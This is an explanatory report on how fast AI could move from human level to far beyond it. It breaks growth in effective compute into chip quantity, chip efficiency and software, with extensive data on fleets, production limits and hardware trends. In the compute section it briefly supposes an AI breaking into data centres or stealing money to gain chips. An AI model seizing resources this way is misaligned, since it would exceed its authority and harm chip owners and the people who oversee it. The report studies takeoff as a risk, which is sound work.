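# Compute, Hardware Efficiency and Software Efficiency in a Fast AI Takeoff: Which Is Needed and Which Is Most Uncertain

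## The three quantities that multiply an AI system's capability

An AI takeoff is the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so each design could lead to a stronger one. He called the result an intelligence explosion. Developers now train AI systems on data using specialised computer chips, which they install in data centres by the tens of thousands or more, and run the finished systems on similar chips. They can therefore make a system more capable by using more chips, better chips, or methods that get more out of each chip. The pace of a takeoff depends on how quickly these three factors can improve and how much AI systems themselves speed up that improvement.

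### What counts as fast

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by duration. A slow one takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. In 2018, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a definition that doesn't require measuring intelligence: a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* applies the same four-to-one ratio to estimates of past world output. Growth sped up too abruptly to count as slow between 4000 and 3000 BC, and probably also between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, though records for the earlier period are sparse. A fast takeoff in this economic sense would therefore be very rare but not unprecedented.

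Economic and technical measures of takeoff speed can give different results. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* describes an economy in which AI is at first a small part. AI could improve gradually for years with little effect on total output, which would then jump once the AI part overtook the rest. AI could also improve explosively while regulation, slow adoption or other bottlenecks hold output back.

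Recent modellers mostly measure takeoff as the time between two levels of AI capability, but they choose different levels. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023), written for Open Philanthropy, measures from the point when AI can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to the point when it can automate 100%. The median simulation took about three years, and one in ten took 0.8 years or less. Davidson's best guess for the later stretch, from full automation of cognitive tasks to superintelligence, was under a year. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) measures from the full automation of coding at an AI company to superintelligence, defined as AI that leads the best humans by twice as much as they lead the median professional. One of the group's forecasters gave a 30% chance that this would take less than a year.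 METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) starts later still, at the first superhuman AI researcher. People who predict a three-year takeoff and people who predict a one-year takeoff may therefore expect the same future but be measuring different parts of it.

From here on, "fast takeoff" means a rise from roughly human-level AI to far beyond it within a year or less, a definition that suits most of this work. Much of that range is only "moderate" in Bostrom's terms. The strongest versions, in which the whole rise takes days or hours, have lost support. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, calls such a takeoff very unlikely because chips are limited and training a new leading model takes about three months. It adds that the language models of early 2025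 were arguably human-level by the standards of the older discussion, yet no leap to superintelligence had followed. The AI Futures Project's estimated chance of very fast takeoffs also fell when it revised its model in the summer of 2026 to include training time.

### Bostrom's fraction

Bostrom had a formula for the speed of a takeoff, and the later debate about chips and software grew out of it. *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading-group guide to the chapter in question, gives it as follows:

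*rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance*

Optimization power is the effort that people or the system itself put into making the system smarter. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom assessed recalcitrance separately for algorithms, hardware and what he called content. He found it hard to judge for algorithms, but thought it could be very low if everything else was ready and only one insight was missing. It might also be low for content, because a machine could quickly read what human civilisation had already written. It could be low for hardware, since a project could buy more machines immediately and would later benefit from better ones. Bostrom expected optimization power to rise sharply after crossover, the point beyond which the system's own work drives most of its improvement, and concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely.

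The guide breaks this argument into ten steps, but its author did not think they formed a sound argument. The step the author found most contestable was the claim that a high ratio of effort to resistance before crossover would either produce explosive growth by itself or mean that crossover was close. A participant in the discussion argued more simply that cheap hardware and a readable internet help weak AI systems as well as strong ones, so developers would probably have exploited both on the way to human level, leaving little of the easy gain. This has proved largely right for text, at least, since developers have trained language models on enormous quantities of it.

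The numerator and denominator of the fraction also lack units, so nobody can look up whether recalcitrance doubled last year. Instead of measuring intelligence directly, later writers use an identity whose terms do have units.

### Building the identity

The first quantity is compute, which is measured in FLOP, single arithmetic operations such as one addition or one multiplication. To find the compute used in a training run, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues multiply the training time by the number of processing units, the peak speed of each unit, and the utilization rate, which is the share of peak speed that the unit delivers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, puts typical utilization at 30–50% in large runs, because chips spend much of their time waiting for memory and for each other. If a developer runs 100,000 chips for 100 days, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per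 second, at 40% utilization, the run uses about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Software comes in through a comparison between years. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, written at OpenAI, asked how much computation it would have taken to reach the abilities of 2018 by scaling up the models of 2012, with the larger size and extra data that this requires "but nothing more clever than that". If the methods of the reference year would have needed ten times the computation to produce the same model, then today's software efficiency is ten, and the run in the example is worth 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP of the older kind. That larger number is its effective compute. In general:

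*effective compute = (number of chips × running time) × computation per chip per second × software efficiency*

The term in brackets is the quantity of compute, the next is hardware efficiency, and the last is software efficiency. The boundaries between them are partly an accounting choice. For instance, better code can raise utilization, and an analyst could credit that gain to either the chip or the software, as long as nobody counts it twice. Hernandez and Brown left it out of their algorithmic figure, along with the gain from lower-precision arithmetic. Utilization cannot contribute much to a takeoff in any case, because a rise from 40% to 100% would be a one-time gain that multiplies effective compute by 2.5.

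Because the terms multiply, their logarithms add, and so do their growth rates. Davidson writes this as:

*g(effective compute) = g(software) + g(FLOP per dollar) + g(dollars spent)*

where *g* is the proportional rate of growth at a moment. Yearly percentages do not add in this way: two terms that each double in a year give a fourfold gain, not a threefold one. Orders of magnitude (OOMs, or factors of ten) do add, and this is the main reason that writers on the subject use them.

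Hernandez and Brown calculated the combined growth in physical computation and software efficiency for the largest AI experiments between 2012 and 2018. Physical computation per experiment grew 300,000-fold, and software efficiency, which they measured on an image-recognition task, grew 25-fold. Multiplying the two gives a 7.5-million-fold increase, or about 5.5 OOMs from computation plus 1.4 from software. Better chips contributed only a little of the growth in physical computation. Chip improvements at the original pace of Moore's law, which Hernandez and Brown put at 11-fold over a slightly longer period, would leave a factor of more than 27,000 to come from bigger budgets and the use of many chips in parallel.

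Epoch AI has since split the growth in training compute for leading models from 2018 onwards into three factors. Each year, the number of chips per training run grew by a factor of 1.69, training time by 1.53 and the speed of each chip by 1.41. Together these multiply to about 3.6, somewhat less than the 4.2 that Epoch AI found by measuring compute growth directly, because some models lack data on some of the variables. For models with complete data, the product was 4.3. On a logarithmic scale, extra chips account for about two fifths of the growth, longer runs for a third, and faster chips for the rest.

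Longer training runs help little in a fast takeoff. Extending a three-month run to twelve months quadruples the compute, but the developer has to wait the whole year for the result. If the takeoff has to happen within a year, the quantity of compute depends mostly on the number of chips.

### Where money fits in

Davidson's version of the identity uses dollars where the version above uses chips and running time, but the two are equivalent. Spending is the number of chip-hours times the cost of a chip-hour, and FLOP per dollar is the FLOP in a chip-hour divided by that cost, so the cost cancels when the two are multiplied. Spending is therefore another way of stating the first quantity, and listing it as a fourth would count the chips twice. The same substitution works for electricity, with joules and FLOP per joule.

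The substitution can mislead when prices move. If every developer bids for the same fixed stock of chips, spending rises, FLOP per dollar falls in proportion, and total computation stays the same. A single developer can still gain by taking chips from others. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* separates these effects. It projects that the world's stock of AI compute will grow 2.25-fold a year through December 2027 and that the leading company's share of it will grow 1.5-fold a year, which together give that company about 3.4-fold annual growth. A share cannot exceed 100%, so this second source of growth runs out. In Davidson's simple model without AI automation, growth in effective compute drops from about 0.7 to 0.4 OOMs a year once the largest training run can no longer use a larger fraction of the world's chips.

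Dollar figures also combine causes that the identity separates. Hernandez and Brown cite a public contest, DawnBench, in which the cost of training an image classifier to a set accuracy fell 184-fold, from $2,323 to $12.60, in less than a year. The computation needed for the same accuracy had fallen only tenfold over about four years. Newer chips, cheaper cloud services and better utilization contributed to the drop in cost.

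### The growth that a fast takeoff requires

Davidson and colleagues estimate that a thousandfold rise in effective compute has recently been enough for one "GPT-sized" step in ability, such as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, two generations of OpenAI's language models. A thousandfold rise is almost ten doublings. If one quantity has to produce the whole rise within a year while the other two stay constant, it must double about every 37 days. If all three grow equally, each must grow tenfold over the year, doubling about every 110 days.

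Even under the equal split, each of the three quantities would have to grow about as fast as all three combined had been growing. Davidson and colleagues estimate that effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, from gains of roughly 4.2-fold in physical computation and threefold in algorithms (the exact product is nearer 13).

By the same arithmetic, Bostrom's durations seem to require very fast growth. A thousandfold gain in a week needs a doubling every 17 hours. Davidson and colleagues estimate that, after a long acceleration, progress might conceivably reach a doubling every day or so, at which rate a thousandfold gain would take about ten days.

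The claim that a fast takeoff needs rapid growth in at least one of the three quantities rests on simple arithmetic. For any gain in effective compute, at least one quantity must grow by at least the cube root of that gain, so a thousandfold gain requires at least a tenfold increase in one of them. The arithmetic doesn't determine which one must grow quickly, but knowing the limits on one or two of them narrows the possibilities. If physical compute grows 3.4-fold a year, as AI 2027 projects for the leading company, a thousandfold gain in one year would require software to supply the remaining factor of about 290, doubling every 45 days or so. The claim also assumes that going from human-level AI to far beyond it takes a large gain in effective compute, which is an empirical question.

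If takeoff begins at a fixed level of effective compute, it can go faster in a world that reached that level by spending heavily, because that world has used up fewer of the possible software improvements and has more left for the takeoff itself. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* shows this by adding the logarithms of investment, hardware efficiency and software efficiency, and giving each a limited pool of possible improvement. Its numbers are meant as illustrations. A reader objected that the investment pool is not fixed, because world spending on AI chips keeps growing. The objection affects the size of the effect more than the logic, which only assumes that takeoff starts at a fixed level of effective compute.

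### Two lists of routes

Jacob Cannell, who writes about the physical limits of computing, used a list of this kind in 2023 in an online exchange about the views of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of the idea of a very fast takeoff. In Yudkowsky's scenario, as Cannell described it, an AI slightly smarter than people starts on ordinary hardware and quickly improves itself by many orders of magnitude without using an unrealistic amount of energy. Cannell held that this would take some combination of three things:

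1. software that is many orders of magnitude better on current hardware;
2. chips that are many orders of magnitude better from current factories;
3. a wholly new manufacturing technology, such as nanotechnology, with products many orders of magnitude better than today's.

The list omits building more chips of the present kind. One participant asked why people, or the AI, could not invest far more material and energy. Another argued that chip production was the real bottleneck and energy a minor one. Cannell answered, roughly, that large amounts of hardware arrive slowly, and that ordinary AI progress in the meantime makes a sudden breakaway harder. The omission makes sense for a takeoff lasting days, but it is harder to justify for one lasting a year, when a company may well end up with several times as many chips as it started with.

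Davidson and colleagues also describe three routes, but theirs are feedback loops in which AI takes over the work of improving AI. In the software loop, AI systems find better algorithms, data and training methods. In the chip technology loop, they do semiconductor companies' research and design, so that each chip computes more. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more factories and more chips. A new model takes about three months to train (less for improvements to an existing one), a new chip technology takes many months to bring into factories and produce in large numbers, and a new factory takes years to build. Davidson and colleagues expect the loops to start in that order, each adding to the ones before, so they distinguish an explosion driven by software alone, one driven by software and chip technology, and one that needs all three.

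| Quantity in the identity | Bostrom | Cannell | Davidson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips and running time | Hardware, by purchase | Absent | Chip production |
| Computation per chip | Hardware, by improvement | Better chips from current factories; new manufacturing | Chip technology |
| Software efficiency | Algorithms; content | Better software on current hardware | Software |

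The fit is close but not exact, because improvements in chip technology can also let the same factories make more chips, and a new manufacturing technology might well raise both the number of chips and the quality of each. Davidson and colleagues call their choice of three "natural but somewhat arbitrary", since post-training could be separated from pre-training, or chip design from the machinery that prints chips. These subdivisions don't change the identity, because each only splits one of its terms into smaller ones. The lists add to the identity a cause for the growth in each term and a delay before that growth can begin.

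### From effective compute to abilities

The identity gives an amount of effective compute, but not the abilities that amount will produce. One reason is that software efficiency is defined as a saving in computation at equal performance, so it depends on which performance is measured. Hernandez and Brown found that efficiency doubled about every 16 months on their image-recognition task and about every six months on a translation task, so the same computer would have a different effective compute for each. The AI Futures Project makes the general point in its 2026 update, where it also calls the idea of training compute as a single number that determines capability "increasingly fraught". Its website now shows the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, in place of effective compute. In the underlying model, every tenfold increase in training compute adds the same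 number of points to the index, but we cannot infer from this what a machine with thirty more points could do in a laboratory or a company.

New abilities are a second problem, because a saving at equal performance can be observed only after some system has reached that performance. Hernandez and Brown suspected that most algorithmic progress consists of making new tasks possible. They estimated that scaling up DQN, an earlier game-playing method, to the level of AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, could easily have taken a thousand or more times as much computation, and nobody would ever have run the experiment.

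Developers can use their effective compute to train a larger model or to run more copies of an existing one, and a takeoff driven by automated research would draw on both. Under the scaling assumptions in the model of backfire risks, a hundred times more training compute produces a model ten times the size, trained on ten times the data, and the larger computer that trained it can then run ten times as many copies. The identity has no term for whether ten times as many researchers of slightly higher quality would produce ten times as much research.

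Davidson's framework links compute to abilities by assuming that some amount of computation, however large, would have been enough to train human-level AI with 2020 methods. The gap between AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can do all of them can then be expressed as a multiple of effective compute. Davidson considered anything from about 10 times to about 100 million times plausible.

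## How quickly the quantity of compute could grow

A developer that wants more chips working on a problem can reassign chips it already controls, take over chips that serve someone else, or have new ones made. Reassigning its own chips is quick but limited by the size of its fleet. Taking over other fleets requires contracts or force and is limited by the world's existing stock. Manufacturing can add by far the most chips but takes the longest.

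Epoch AI counts chips in H100-equivalents. One unit has the peak speed of an H100, the Nvidia chip that AI developers used most in 2023 and 2024. A newer chip that runs 2.5 times as fast counts as 2.5 units, so growth measured this way includes some improvement in the chips.

### Moving chips within a laboratory

According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Over that year it split its compute about evenly between serving users and research. In 2024, most of its research compute went to experiments rather than to the final training runs that produce released models. OpenAI doesn't publish the exact split, but if final runs take a quarter of research compute, about 870,000 H100-equivalents serve users, 650,000 run experiments and 220,000 train the next model.

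If OpenAI stopped serving users, its research compute would double, a gain of 0.3 OOMs. If it also cancelled every experiment and put all its chips into one training run, that run would have eight times as many chips as before, a gain of 0.9 OOMs. The second figure assumes that final training runs currently take a quarter of research compute. The gain would be fourfold if they took half and twentyfold if they took a tenth.

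None of this requires construction, so a determined laboratory could probably do most of it within weeks. Extra copies of an existing model could start work at once, whereas a larger training run would need about three months to finish. Taking computing power from users would reduce the revenue that pays for the chips, and taking it from experiments would slow the search for better methods. A run on the whole fleet would also have to span several sites, because the largest data centre in the world at the end of 2025 held about 470,000 units.

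Some chips that run a laboratory's models are outside its control. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) suggests that Microsoft may run OpenAI models for Microsoft's customers on up to a quarter as many chips as OpenAI has in its own fleet. OpenAI probably can't reassign Microsoft's chips to research.

### Taking over other fleets

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's operating AI chips at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most compute together probably used less than half. The rest served cloud customers, smaller developers, and uses such as selecting advertisements and posts on social media. If OpenAI had acquired every AI chip in the world, it would have had seven to ten times as many chips.

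An AI company can gain a lot of compute quickly by renting existing chips. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, an xAI data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of its successor, Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 alone has about a quarter as much compute as Anthropic had at the end of 2025. But buyers compete for the same chips, and the hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30% in early 2026.

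Governments could requisition chips instead. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States, so if the US government seized all of it, it would control roughly five to seven times OpenAI's fleet. Smuggling is slower. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about three years after the United States first restricted exports of advanced AI chips. An AI system that broke into data centres might move faster than smugglers, but it would be limited to existing chips, and owners would probably notice when their machines stopped doing paid work.

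### The hardware overhang

A hardware overhang is a stock of existing chips that a new AI system could start using immediately. The missing insight Bostrom describes could create one. If the first system to include that insight needed little hardware, its owners could buy or rent far more and multiply the system's power within days.

Critics answer that developers would already be using the cheap hardware by the time they reached human level. They doubt that anyone would spend years perfecting a promising system on a small machine. One defence is that weaker systems might be unable to use the extra resources, but this moves the sudden jump to an earlier step without explaining it. Another is that a human-level system could earn or steal the money for more chips. That would make a big difference to a group with a modest budget, but much less to OpenAI, which has committed about $50 billion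 to compute for 2026.

The figures for 2025 mostly support the critics. Epoch AI estimates that 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents were operating at the end of that year. The overhang would have been more than ten-thousandfold for a team that made the breakthrough on a thousand chips, but at most tenfold for a developer of OpenAI's size. The gain would also happen only once, because after taking every existing chip the developer would have no more to take.

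The overhang is also shrinking. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20% of the world's AI compute. Their compute quadruples each year while the world's total triples, so their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. At that point, acquiring all the remaining chips would increase their compute by only a quarter.

A sudden advance in software could let the same chips run a hundred times as many copies of a model, and people sometimes call this an overhang too. In the identity, this gain is part of software efficiency, so counting it again under hardware would overstate the total.

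### How fast the stock is growing

The longest data series on the world's stock of AI computing capacity is in Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Measurements of the largest laboratories, training runs and data centres cover shorter periods.

| Quantity | Period | Growth per year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| World AI computing capacity | From 2022 | 3.3-fold | Emberson |
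| World AI computing capacity | Latest year, reported November 2026 | 2.6-fold | Epoch AI |
| New capacity added each quarter | From 2024 | 2.5-fold | Epoch AI |
| OpenAI's fleet | 2024 and 2025 | About 4-fold | Epoch AI |
| Compute in the largest training runs | Data thin after early 2025 | 4- to 5-fold | Epoch AI |
| Largest single data centre | From August 2024 | 3.3-fold | Epoch AI |

Growth in the world's stock of compute has slowed since the rush for chips that followed ChatGPT, when quarterly additions grew about sixfold in a year. If additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total will approach the same growth rate. It appears to be nearly there, having recently grown 2.6-fold a year. OpenAI's compute grew faster than the world's because its share of the total increased. Unless production accelerates, the largest training runs can keep growing four- or fivefold a year only while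 the leading laboratories can keep increasing their share of the world's chips.

Removing the improvement in chips lowers all these rates. Computation per dollar has risen about 30% a year, which leaves roughly 1.9-fold growth in the quantity of new capacity. OpenAI's disclosures allow a similar correction, since its data centres' computing capacity quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025 while their power capacity tripled. Growth can be much faster in a single quarter. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, Broadcom increased its shipments of Google's TPU chips by about 65%, and the computing capacity of those shipments doubled because newer chips made up more of them.

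Colossus 1 was the largest single site in September 2024, with 100,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts its successor at 1.475 million in late November 2026, which is a doubling about every seven months. Meta's Hyperion, the largest site planned for the start of 2028, should have about 3.7 million, which would lengthen the doubling time to about ten months.

### What holds production back

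Even a factory with spare capacity takes months to deliver chips. Manufacturers make the logic die, the part that does the arithmetic, about 16 weeks before a finished chip ships. About eight weeks before shipment, they package it with high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds it data. Epoch AI allows between half a quarter and two quarters more before the chip is running in a data centre. A wafer that enters production today therefore becomes working compute in roughly five to ten months. In the first months of a takeoff, almost all the new chips would be ones companies had ordered before it began.

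Switching factories from phone chips to AI chips would not be enough to raise production much, because AI chips also need advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips used only about 12% of the world's advanced logic dies in 2025. If dies were the only constraint, production could grow about eightfold without any new logic factories. But the same four companies used more than 90% of advanced packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory, so there was little left to divert. Packaging capacity can grow fairly fast. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC raised its own from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 two years later, slightly more than doubling it each year.

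Memory was probably the tightest constraint by late 2025, and three companies make most of the high-bandwidth kind. Relieving that shortage means expanding memory chip factories or building new ones. A new chip factory takes years to build, and the most advanced ones depend on lithography machines from a single Dutch company, ASML.

Data centres can go up faster than chip factories. Epoch AI recorded no computing capacity at Colossus 2 at the end of February 2025 and about 280,000 H100-equivalents by mid-October. Larger projects take longer. Hyperion appears in the same records from December 2024 and is projected to open about three years later. Each site also needs electricity. A leading chip draws around 1,000 watts, and cooling and other equipment roughly double that, so a million chips need about two gigawatts, the output of two large nuclear reactors. Grid connections of that size often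 take years, though developers can shorten the wait by generating power on site.

Plentiful electricity does not help much without good chips. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres. They counted cooling units in satellite images, estimated how much heat the units could remove, and used this to infer the campus's power and number of chips. They estimate that it holds 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That was about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, or nearer 5% using the later figure for Colossus 2.

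Huawei's best chip at the site, the Ascend 910C, has about three quarters of an H100's speed, while Nvidia's current chips have about 2.5 times that speed. Huawei also makes far fewer chips than Nvidia. By the end of March 2026 it had sold about 907,000 of the 910C worldwide, which together would have less than half the computing capacity of Colossus 2. A country with land, power and money can therefore still be years behind if it can't get enough advanced chips.

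Money could become the limit for the leading companies too. Epoch AI expected annual spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output. Once the top laboratories have taken most of the existing stock of chips, keeping up fourfold annual growth in compute would require this spending to more than double every year, even with better chips. If spending only doubled each year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI thinks such growth is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the whole economy.

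By May 2026, the cloud companies leading the expansion were putting most of their operating profits into capital spending. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, the five companies as a group would have to draw on savings or raise money from lenders and investors. A credit squeeze would slow orders for new chips but leave existing ones running, so it would affect growth over several years much more than growth over a few months.

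### Factories built by robots

The chip production feedback loop could eventually loosen several of these limits. AI systems would control robots that mine and transport raw materials and build and run chip factories. The new chips would run more and better AI systems, which would control more robots, design better ones and build the next factories faster.

Davidson and colleagues think there is about an 80% chance that this loop is strong enough to accelerate by itself if regulation and other human obstacles don't interfere, compared with about 50% for software alone. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, so doubling the inputs doubles the output even if the technology never improves. If the robots also improve, the output more than doubles. Scarce raw materials could make it less than double, although they argue that innovation has historically more than made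 up for scarcity.

The loop could also run for a long time before it reached a physical limit. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) measures the room for growth by how much energy chips could use. It starts from an estimate that AI chips consume 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity and supposes that this share could rise a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could raise total energy capture by a further factor of about 3,000, for a combined increase of about 300,000 times, or 5 OOMs. Collecting all the sun's energy in space would add about 9 more OOMs.

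These ceilings are rough, and their starting point is already out of date. A share of 0.1–0.3% corresponds to an average of about 3 to 10 gigawatts, while AI data centres had reached tens of gigawatts of capacity by late 2025. There is still plenty of room for growth. If computing capacity keeps growing 2.5-fold a year and chips keep becoming 40% more energy-efficient each year, AI's power use will grow about 1.8-fold a year and take more than twenty years to increase 300,000-fold.

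This loop has the longest lags of the three because every cycle includes building and equipping factories. It also depends on robots that can do many different kinds of physical work. Robotics has progressed more slowly than other parts of AI, which is one reason Davidson and colleagues expect this loop to start last. AI might later find quicker ways to build factories, but the first robot-built factories would still have to produce chips before those chips could speed up the next round of building.

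### A month, a year and a decade

The estimates below start from a laboratory like OpenAI at the end of 2025 and leave out improvements in chips. The one-year figures for the laboratory assume that its power capacity triples again. The extreme cases assume that it takes every AI chip in the world and uses them all for a single training run, which would end every other use of AI.

| Time available | Research as a whole | One training run | Extreme case |
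|---|---|---|---|
| A month | 0.3 OOMs | 0.9 OOMs | 1.7–1.9 OOMs |
| A year | 0.8 OOMs | 1.4 OOMs | 2.0–2.2 OOMs |

Over a decade, the world's stock of compute matters more than any one laboratory's share. If chip production stayed at its latest annual level, the stock would grow about sevenfold, or 0.9 OOMs, before subtracting chips that wear out. If production kept growing at its recent pace, the gain would be between 2.5 and 3 OOMs, but the spending required would soon be implausible without an economic transformation. A robot workforce that arrived early in the decade could push the gain higher; Forethought's rough upper limit for Earth is 5 OOMs.

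The short-term figures are fairly well known. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* has typical error margins of a factor of about 1.5, or less than 0.2 OOMs. Two estimates of OpenAI's fleet, one based on disclosed electrical power and the other on reported cloud spending, differ by only about 6%. The split of compute between experiments and final training runs is less certain and could change the training-run column by a few tenths of an OOM. The ten-year range covers several OOMs because it depends on whether investors keep paying and when robots can build factories.

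Using more chips could not by itself raise effective compute a thousandfold (3 OOMs) within a year, even in the extreme case. If a laboratory tripled its chip fleet and moved its chips to research or to a single run, better chips and software would still have to provide a factor of roughly 40 to 170.

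## How quickly chips could become more efficient

At recent rates, a year of chip improvements would multiply effective compute by about 1.5, a small part of the remaining factor of 40 to 170. AI systems that took over chip design might speed this up, but factories would still have to make the new chips, and physics limits how efficient chips can become.

### What makes a chip better

A chip computes by turning tiny electrical switches, called transistors, on and off and sending signals along the wires between them. For decades, most progress came from shrinking the transistors, so that more fitted on a chip and each took less energy to switch. The number of transistors per chip doubled about every two years, a trend known as Moore's law. Shrinking has become slower and more expensive, so designers now depend more on other improvements.

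Lower-precision arithmetic has been an important source of efficiency gains. Neural networks work well with rounded numbers, and halving the number of bits in each number roughly doubles the number of operations a chip can do per second. Common formats have gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to go lower.

Designers also build circuits for multiplying grids of numbers, the calculation that AI needs most. An ordinary core in an Nvidia chip does one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle. The Tensor Cores that Nvidia introduced in 2017 did 64 of each. Google's first TPU, a chip designed only to run neural networks, delivered 30 times as much performance per watt as the graphics chips of its day, according to *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026). A gain of that size comes from removing circuits the task doesn't need, and a designer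 can remove them only once. The performance of Google's later machines still grew 3,600-fold over five generations, though part of this came from linking more chips into each machine.

Moving data often takes more energy than computing with it. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimate that one 16-bit operation uses about 150 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules), while reading a single bit from main memory uses about 5,000. Fetching a 16-bit number therefore takes roughly 500 times as much energy as doing arithmetic on it. Faster memory, shorter links and circuits that reuse each number many times can make a chip more useful without adding arithmetic capacity.

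### Recent trends

Estimates of progress per dollar depend on which chips they count. Across generations of AI chips since the early 2010s, computation per dollar has grown a little over 30% a year, doubling about every 2.5 years. In a newer series from Epoch AI, which weights each chip by what buyers spent on it, estimated growth was 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Computation per dollar in that series grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then about doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

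Prices also include the seller's profit. By the same measure, Google's TPU v6e gives about 2.5 times as much computation per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, largely because Google pays what its manufacturing partners charge, while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's margin. A developer that designed its own chips could make a similar one-time gain without any advance in technology.

Speed per chip has grown faster than speed per dollar, because newer chips cost more. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) found in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that 16-bit speed doubled every 1.43 years, or grew about 62% a year. Epoch AI reports only 36% a year for 16-bit arithmetic, but it treats Tensor Cores as a separate source of improvement. Del Sozzo and colleagues argue for including Tensor Cores in the 16-bit figure, since AI developers use them for most of their work.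 They also criticise "Huang's law", a popular estimate named after Nvidia's chief executive, for comparing 16-bit speeds on old chips with 4-bit speeds on new ones. This comparison nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress, and it relies on reducing the number of bits, which designers can't keep doing.

Energy efficiency has improved at a similar pace to cost. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) finds that it doubles every two years. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026) reports that the energy Nvidia's data centre chips use for a trillion 16-bit operations fell from 14.14 joules in 2016 to 0.44 in 2024.

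| Measure | Growth per year | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation per dollar, weighted by spending, 2023–2025 | 49% | 1.7 years | Epoch AI |
| Computation per dollar, since the early 2010s | 32% | 2.5 years | Epoch AI |
| 16-bit speed per chip, Nvidia | 62% | 1.4 years | Del Sozzo and colleagues |
| Memory size and bandwidth per chip, Nvidia | 23% | 3.3–3.4 years | Del Sozzo and colleagues |
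| Computation per joule, leading chips | 40% | 2 years | Epoch AI |
| 16-bit computation per joule, Nvidia | 45% | 1.9 years | *To Store or To Regenerate?* |
| Computation per joule at each chip's lowest precision, Nvidia | 72% | 1.3 years | *To Store or To Regenerate?* |

Memory has improved much more slowly than arithmetic, so a newer chip may spend more of its time waiting for data. Counting operations would then overstate its usefulness. Counting operations can also understate usefulness. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* from November 2026 reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Running a model depends heavily on memory and on the links between chips, so better systems can raise output by more than their arithmetic speed suggests. Some of the difference may also come from better software for running models, which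 the identity counts elsewhere.

All of these rates are far too slow for a fast takeoff. A tenfold gain in computation per dollar takes almost six years at 49% a year, and a tenfold gain in computation per joule takes almost seven years at 40% a year.

### How much room physics leaves

Nearly all present chips use a technology called CMOS, in which a transistor stores a small electrical charge to represent a bit and loses most of that energy as heat when the bit changes. Ho and colleagues estimate how efficient such chips could become by adding the energy lost in transistors to the energy lost in wires:

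*energy per operation = (energy per switch × switches per operation) + (capacitance per metre × average wire length × wires per operation × voltage²)*

A wire's capacitance, the amount of charge it holds at a given voltage, has barely fallen per metre in one or two decades. Designers can't easily reduce it because thinner wires have more resistance and carry signals more slowly, and the best insulating materials tend to be too brittle to survive manufacturing. Lowering the voltage saves more energy, because energy use falls with the square of the voltage.

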